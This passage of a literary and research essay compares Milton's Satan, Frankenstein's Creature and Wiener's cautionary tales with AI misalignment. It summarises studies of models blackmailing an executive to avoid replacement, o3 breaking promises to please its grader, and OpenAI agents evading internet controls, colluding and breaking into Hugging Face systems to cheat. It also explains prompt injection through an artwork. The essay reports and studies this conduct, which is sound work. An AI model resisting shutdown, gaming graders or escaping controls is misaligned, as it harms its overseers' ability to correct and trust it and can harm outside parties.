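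A machine can also go wrong in a way that involves neither. Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) distinguishes between constraints, which a machine can't alter, and preferences, which leave other behaviour possible. If the builder of a chess machine doesn't make the rules of chess into constraints and gives the machine the power to learn, it "may change without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely, even though it hasn't refused an order.

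### The monkey's paw

Samuel concedes more than he seems to have noticed when he writes of "subsidiary intentions", because an aim can follow strictly from a programmer's instructions and still be one the programmer would hate.

Wiener illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". An old soldier brings back from India a dried paw that grants its owner three wishes. His host wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the host's son works comes to say that the son has died in an accident and the company is offering the family £200. The parents wish for their son back, hear a knock at the door, and use the last wish to send his ghost away. Wiener says that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

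Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory as its programmers defined it, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition included survival. He thought the United States and Russia might both be considering learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used such weapons, so the programmers would have to rely on a game whose rules were guesswork.

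The 1960 article has a more everyday example. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than he can sell. Wiener concludes that anyone who starts a machine they can't easily stop should first make sure that its goal is what they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

People usually get what they want by checking how things are going and correcting course. Wiener worried that a fast machine might finish before anyone understood what it was doing, leaving no chance to correct it. He says in *God and Golem, Inc.* that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. He didn't think failsafe devices were enough, because they work only against dangers that someone has already recognised. For jobs like translation, where success is hard to define, he wanted a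 human expert to judge and correct the machine's work.

Wiener says that all his tales of magic are about this kind of literal-mindedness, but "The Fisherman and the Jinni", from the *Thousand and One Nights*, is not. In that story, a fisherman opens a jar in which King Solomon had imprisoned a rebellious spirit. The jinni had at first meant to reward whoever freed him, but after ages in the jar he decided to kill his rescuer instead. The fisherman is in danger because the jinni has a grievance and a will of his own, not because anyone worded a wish badly. This makes the jinni much more like Satan, or like the Creature whom misery made a fiend. Wiener treats the jinni and the monkey's paw as examples of the same danger, but more careful instructions would help only with the paw.

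### Opponent or servant

In his earlier book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener asks which of two kinds of devil a scientist is up against. The Manichaeans, followers of an ancient religion, believed in an independent power of evil. Their devil is a cunning opponent who changes his methods when you start to work them out. The theologian Augustine thought evil was only a lack of good. Wiener's Augustinian devil can be very hard to beat, but he is stupid and doesn't change his methods to thwart anyone.

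Wiener thinks nature is like the Augustinian devil. A physicist can take as long as he likes over an experiment because nature won't change to counter his methods, but a chess player can lose to an alert adversary through a single mistake. Wiener adds that scientists get so used to an honourable enemy that unprincipled people in war and politics easily fool them.

Wiener wasn't talking about machines, but the distinction applies well to them. The monkey's paw is Augustinian, since the fault lies in the wish and the paw doesn't stop anyone from making a better wish. Samuel's program was Manichaean towards the person playing against it, because it adapted to that person's tricks. But it was Augustinian towards Samuel, its programmer, because he could print out its weights at any time and it didn't alter them to mislead him. A learning machine becomes its maker's opponent only if it works against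 his attempts to understand or correct it, and some recent tests of AI systems are designed to detect this.

Wiener seems to have changed his mind more than once about whether machines would go that far. In 1949 he wrote an essay for the general public that wasn't published at the time. John Markoff later described it in a *New York Times* piece that Beyond THC reposted. In the essay, Wiener warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories kept valuing people as they did, and that any independence people give a learning machine might let it defy their wishes. By the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he was calmer. He thought the machines of the day were far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves, and that the real danger was some people using them to control others.

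In 1960 Wiener was worried again, and compared intelligent machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both clever and obedient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He supposed that many Greek philosophers owned by less intelligent Romans must have ended up running their owners' lives.

The comparison is a good argument that a clever servant may be hard to control, but a weaker argument that a clever machine will want to resist. The Greek slave had his own wishes before anyone bought him, while Samuel's program had only the aim Samuel gave it. Apart from his remark about a chess machine that turns into something else, Wiener says little about where a machine would get a different aim.

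Samuel remained unconvinced. He conceded to Burck in 1964 that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which could act independently of them, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) calls Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and says they had proved largely unjustified.

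In the same comments, though, Samuel discusses a 1952 paper in which Wiener was more relaxed. Wiener said then that machines were much less complex than human beings and that their dangers weren't those of an independent will. Samuel points out that this confidence rested partly on the belief that computers would always be severely limited, and that Wiener hadn't foreseen how fast they would improve. In 1964, Samuel had himself relied on the brain's complexity to explain why an independent machine was so unlikely.

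## Satan and the Creature in arguments about AI (1968 to 2026)

Four years after Samuel told Burck that a machine with a will of its own was a very remote prospect, cinema audiences saw one in HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL kills four of the five astronauts on board. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Kubrick, explained the killings in a sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). As Hryszko (2026) recounts in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, HAL had orders to report information accurately but also to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. With the crew dead, it would have nobody to lie to. This explanation involves no pride or grievance, so HAL is closer to Wiener's monkey's paw than to Satan.

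The androids in Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) are much more Miltonic. Roy Batty misquotes a line from Blake so that the angels fall instead of rising. He then finds the man who designed him, asks for a longer life, and kills him when he learns that he can't have one.

Scott's *Alien: Covenant* (2017), which he had planned to call *Alien: Paradise Lost*, opens with the industrialist Peter Weyland talking to David, an android he has just switched on. When David points out that Weyland will die and he won't, Weyland tells him to pour the tea. Years later, after Weyland's death, David is breeding monsters on a planet whose people he has wiped out. A human ship arrives with Walter, a later model with David's face. Walter explains that David made people uneasy, so the company built his successors with fewer complications and without the ability to create. David asks him to choose: "Serve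 in heaven or reign in hell?" Walter sides with the humans, but David defeats him, takes his place and leaves with about two thousand sleeping colonists in his care.

David has better grounds for contempt than Satan did, because his maker is weaker than he is and will soon die. Walter fills Abdiel's role, but the company took away much of the freedom that made Abdiel's loyalty worth having. David is also an unreliable reader. He credits Byron with "Ozymandias", and Walter corrects him, saying that Percy Shelley wrote it.

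Other films focus more on what the maker owes. *A Terminator, a Transformer, and Job Meet* (Jones, 2017) discusses Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), in which a company plans a robot child that can love. An employee asks what responsibility a person would have towards a robot that loved them. Her boss replies, "didn't God create Adam to love him?" Victor Frankenstein expected gratitude for much the same reason.

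### Who plays which part

Commentators on AI have borrowed from these stories freely, and they disagree about which character the AI is.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and his co-author "Spellchecker" (apparently Microsoft's spellchecker) write that God "faced a similar Control Problem with people." They compare angels to friendly AIs and free will to a non-deterministic algorithm. Neither comparison fits Milton's poem well. A third of his angels revolt, and acting partly at random makes an algorithm unpredictable without making it responsible for what it does. The paper also leaves unclear whether God corresponds to the programmer or to the superintelligence. Milton's God is both the maker and the strongest being, but a developer might not remain stronger than the AI.

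Yampolskiy and his co-author make a better argument elsewhere in the paper. Some people whose parents raised them to serve God reason their way out of it, so a very intelligent machine might reason its way out of its built-in friendliness to humans. This is quite close to Satan's doubt. But people who lose their faith had other wishes all along, and the argument needs an explanation of where a machine would get such wishes.

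In *Milton's Apple and Ours*, published in First Things, Mark Edmundson worries about the people who use AI. He sees Satan as the god of technology, who invents cannon and whose followers build a city in Hell. He compares AI to the apple and says it appeals to the self-love that Eve showed when she admired her reflection. Edmundson wants people to judge each new machine by the values of the garden, such as gratitude and care for others. That may be good advice, but Milton doesn't associate technology only with Satan. In *Paradise Lost* the gate of Heaven opens by itself, and the Son drives out the rebels in a chariot that moves without horses.

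Since Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein* (2025), writers on AI have favoured Victor, the maker who walks away from his creation. In an interview replayed on WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025), del Toro said he wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros". His Victor has a rich backer who hopes to live forever, and Victor treats the Creature as cruelly as his own father treated him. The Star's *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate* (2025) takes the novel's lesson to be "don't walk away from what you create". Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) also argues that the interesting question comes after the laboratory scene, when Victor has to decide what he owes. Patricca's *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* (2026) says "We are Victor now", and Luzzi's *AI's Frankenstein Moment* (2026) recommends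 the novel as a help in dealing with AI.

The charge fits AI companies better as a complaint that they avoid responsibility for what their products do to other people. It doesn't fit very well literally, because Victor fled within minutes, whereas developers go on testing, retraining and selling their models. The political scientist Eileen Hunt, speaking on WBUR, finds a second lesson in the novel that conflicts with the first. She compares Victor's fear that two creatures might breed and destroy humanity with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. Someone who takes that fear seriously may conclude that the responsible thing is to stop making creatures, though Hunt still calls Victor's destruction of the mate cruel.

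Kauss (2026), in *We created AI and found ourselves back in Eden*, describes his online artwork, in which an AI enters a simulated garden once a month and has to collect every fruit except the apple. If it meets the serpent, it receives a message that the ban no longer applies. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which a system, while working, comes across text meant to override its instructions. Kauss had never understood why an all-knowing God would test anyone. Developers have an obvious reason to test an AI, because they don't know what it will do.

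Kauss's comparison doesn't depend on any claim about what the AI feels, but it does change the temptation. Milton's serpent tells Eve that God's threat is empty, saying that he has eaten the fruit himself and lived. He doesn't claim that God has lifted the ban, and Eve knows she is breaking God's command. A system that obeys an injected message may instead be mistaken about who gave the command.

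These analogies rest on assumptions that researchers can partly check: that a made mind may turn on its maker when something displaces it, that pride or resentment drives the revolt, and that a made mind learns its role from what it reads. The experiments below weren't designed to test Milton, so comparing them with his poem is a matter of interpretation.

### Models that face replacement

Satan revolts after the Son's elevation lowers his standing. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", harmful acts by AI models that work on their own as agents. The researchers gave each model a job in a fictional company, where it faced either replacement or a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's aims. In the best-known scenario, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown.

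The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. By Hryszko's figures, the models that blackmailed most often did so in 79% to 96% of runs, with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 at the top of that range. Telling the models not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't end it. Some models used blackmail even when their replacement had the same goals. Hryszko takes this as a sign that the threat to the system itself mattered, not only the threat to its goals.

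Anthropic's researchers later offered a less Satanic explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They think the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits their explanation, since the model's safety training was attached to the character called Claude. However, in the 2025 study, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. This is some evidence that it wasn't knowingly playing along with a test, although a model continuing a story might also write that the events in it are real.

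Small changes in the situation made a large difference. Hryszko reports that in a follow-up by Gomez (2025), blackmail fell from about 39% to 1% when ten models had a way to take the problem to someone outside. Hryszko then ran 3,000 trials on four models, changing only how the instructions described the relationship between the AI and the people around it. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, coercive outputs fell from 41.5% to 19%. The other three models produced too few coercive outputs for a useful comparison, so this result depends on a single model.

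In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. The company attributed most of the earlier misbehavior to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly covered tool use. This gap is a little like the neglect the Creature complains of, because the maker had left part of the upbringing undone.

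A perfect score on one test can mislead, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero partly because it was trained on similar scenarios, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own. Even so, the later models don't respond with blackmail when they face the same threat of replacement, so displacement doesn't have to lead to this behaviour, though it can in a badly prepared model.

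### Disobedience without pride

The usual objection is that comparing AI to Satan attributes human motives to software. Samuel said that a machine has no will. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call a self-aware machine that rebels "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI. They expect more trouble from bad design and people who build harmful systems on purpose.

The objection is a good one against Satan as a psychological portrait, but it is much less reassuring about safety, because a system can defy its developers without resenting them. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training favours whatever scores well. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or to do what the grader rewards. Normally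 the two coincide, so the model's behaviour doesn't show which it has learned.

Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task.

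An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. On coding tasks, the models also leaned more towards the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. The strength of the trend varied by task, and the versions OpenAI releases do get safety training.

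The late version of o3 disobeys its developers to satisfy a scoring system they set up. Because it follows that system too closely, rather than refusing to serve, as Satan did, it has more in common with Samuel's checkers program and its figure of merit.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek a high score for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Their measure doesn't distinguish between the two. A model of the second kind would submit for as long as submission was useful, as Satan predicted he would if God pardoned him.

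Models can also break rules together without a shared grievance. Satan recruits his angels with a speech about liberty, but in one 2026 case a shared interest in better scores was apparently enough to bring a group of OpenAI agents together. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes how the agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet during security evaluations, turned a package server into a message board, and broke into some of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A main reason was that they were trying to cheat on their tasks. According to an independent investigation, agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" but joined in because they thought the cheating research would be useful.

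### Learning a part from books

The Creature reads *Paradise Lost* as history and looks for himself in it. *Victor Frankenstein, ABD*, a Public Books review of del Toro's film, compares him with large language models, which also learn from texts without the context to understand them. The reviewer's claim that Milton inspired the Creature to torment Victor puts too much of the blame on the poem. But researchers can test the more general idea, that what a mind reads can give it a role, by changing the text a language model learns from.

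For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four fairly small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AIs behaved badly for the third model and well for the fourth. The researchers then gave each model two sets of questions, made up of thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

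| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. They also worked better than no examples, perhaps because many of the good documents show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it. This result is consistent with *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton's pamphlet against the licensing of books, in which he refused to praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue" that never meets temptation.

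After further training as a chat assistant, the model with the good examples kept its lead, and even the one with the bad examples did better than the model that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. So reading stories about wicked machines doesn't necessarily make a model wicked, even if it pushes the model slightly that way at first. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task, and these models are far weaker than current ones.

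Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in Anthropic's much more capable models. They think Claude most likely learned how AIs behave from science fiction. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answer. These results don't isolate the influence of Milton's Satan, who is one of a great many characters in the training data. But of the three assumptions, the one about reading has the best experimental support.

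### A god for machines

If reading can shape a model, a developer could try giving it a religion. Habdank proposes "Simulation Theology", a worldview in which the universe is a computer simulation and a being outside it uses human lives as training data. Because humanity is the whole point of the simulation, the being would have no reason to keep it running if people died out or lost their freedom, and the AI would end with it. The AI therefore has a purpose to share and a stake in human survival, and it can't deceive the being, which sees everything it does.

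Habdank sets out the deterrent as an inequality. A harmful plan is irrational whenever *p* × *q* × *L* > *G*, where *p* is the probability the AI gives to the worldview, *q* is the chance that the plan would bring intervention or the end of the simulation, *L* is the value the AI places on the simulation continuing, and *G* is what it expects to gain. If *L* is 1,000, *q* is 0.1 and *G* is 5, an AI that gives the worldview a 10% chance expects to lose 10 and holds back. At 1%, it expects to lose only 1 and goes ahead.

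Habdank admits that the worldview won't deter an AI that doesn't believe it. Satan illustrates this problem, since he met God daily and still came to doubt that God had made him or was all-powerful. Habdank's AI would have much less evidence for its god, who stays out of view. Habdank also thinks honesty requires developers to tell the AI that they constructed the worldview and that nobody knows whether it is true.

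Experience might weaken the belief further. Satan decided after one day of war that God was fallible, and an AI that did some harm and met no punishment could reason the same way. Habdank replies that the being tolerates some harm and that the AI can't know how much. That is consistent, but the AI would find it hard to distinguish a god who tolerates harm from no god at all.

Even an AI that believed in an all-seeing observer might not obey. Satan continues his revolt after his confession in Book IV. The observer also resembles a grader, and a model like the late version of o3 might try to work out what the observer rewards. Habdank recognizes the danger of obedience that lasts only as long as the belief, so he wants the AI to care about human flourishing first, with the observer as a backstop.

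If an AI cared about people in that way, it might not need the simulation story. Habdank proposes to test this experimentally by comparing the full worldview with a plain statement that human flourishing matters, and with the same rules without the story. He hasn't yet trained any model on Simulation Theology.
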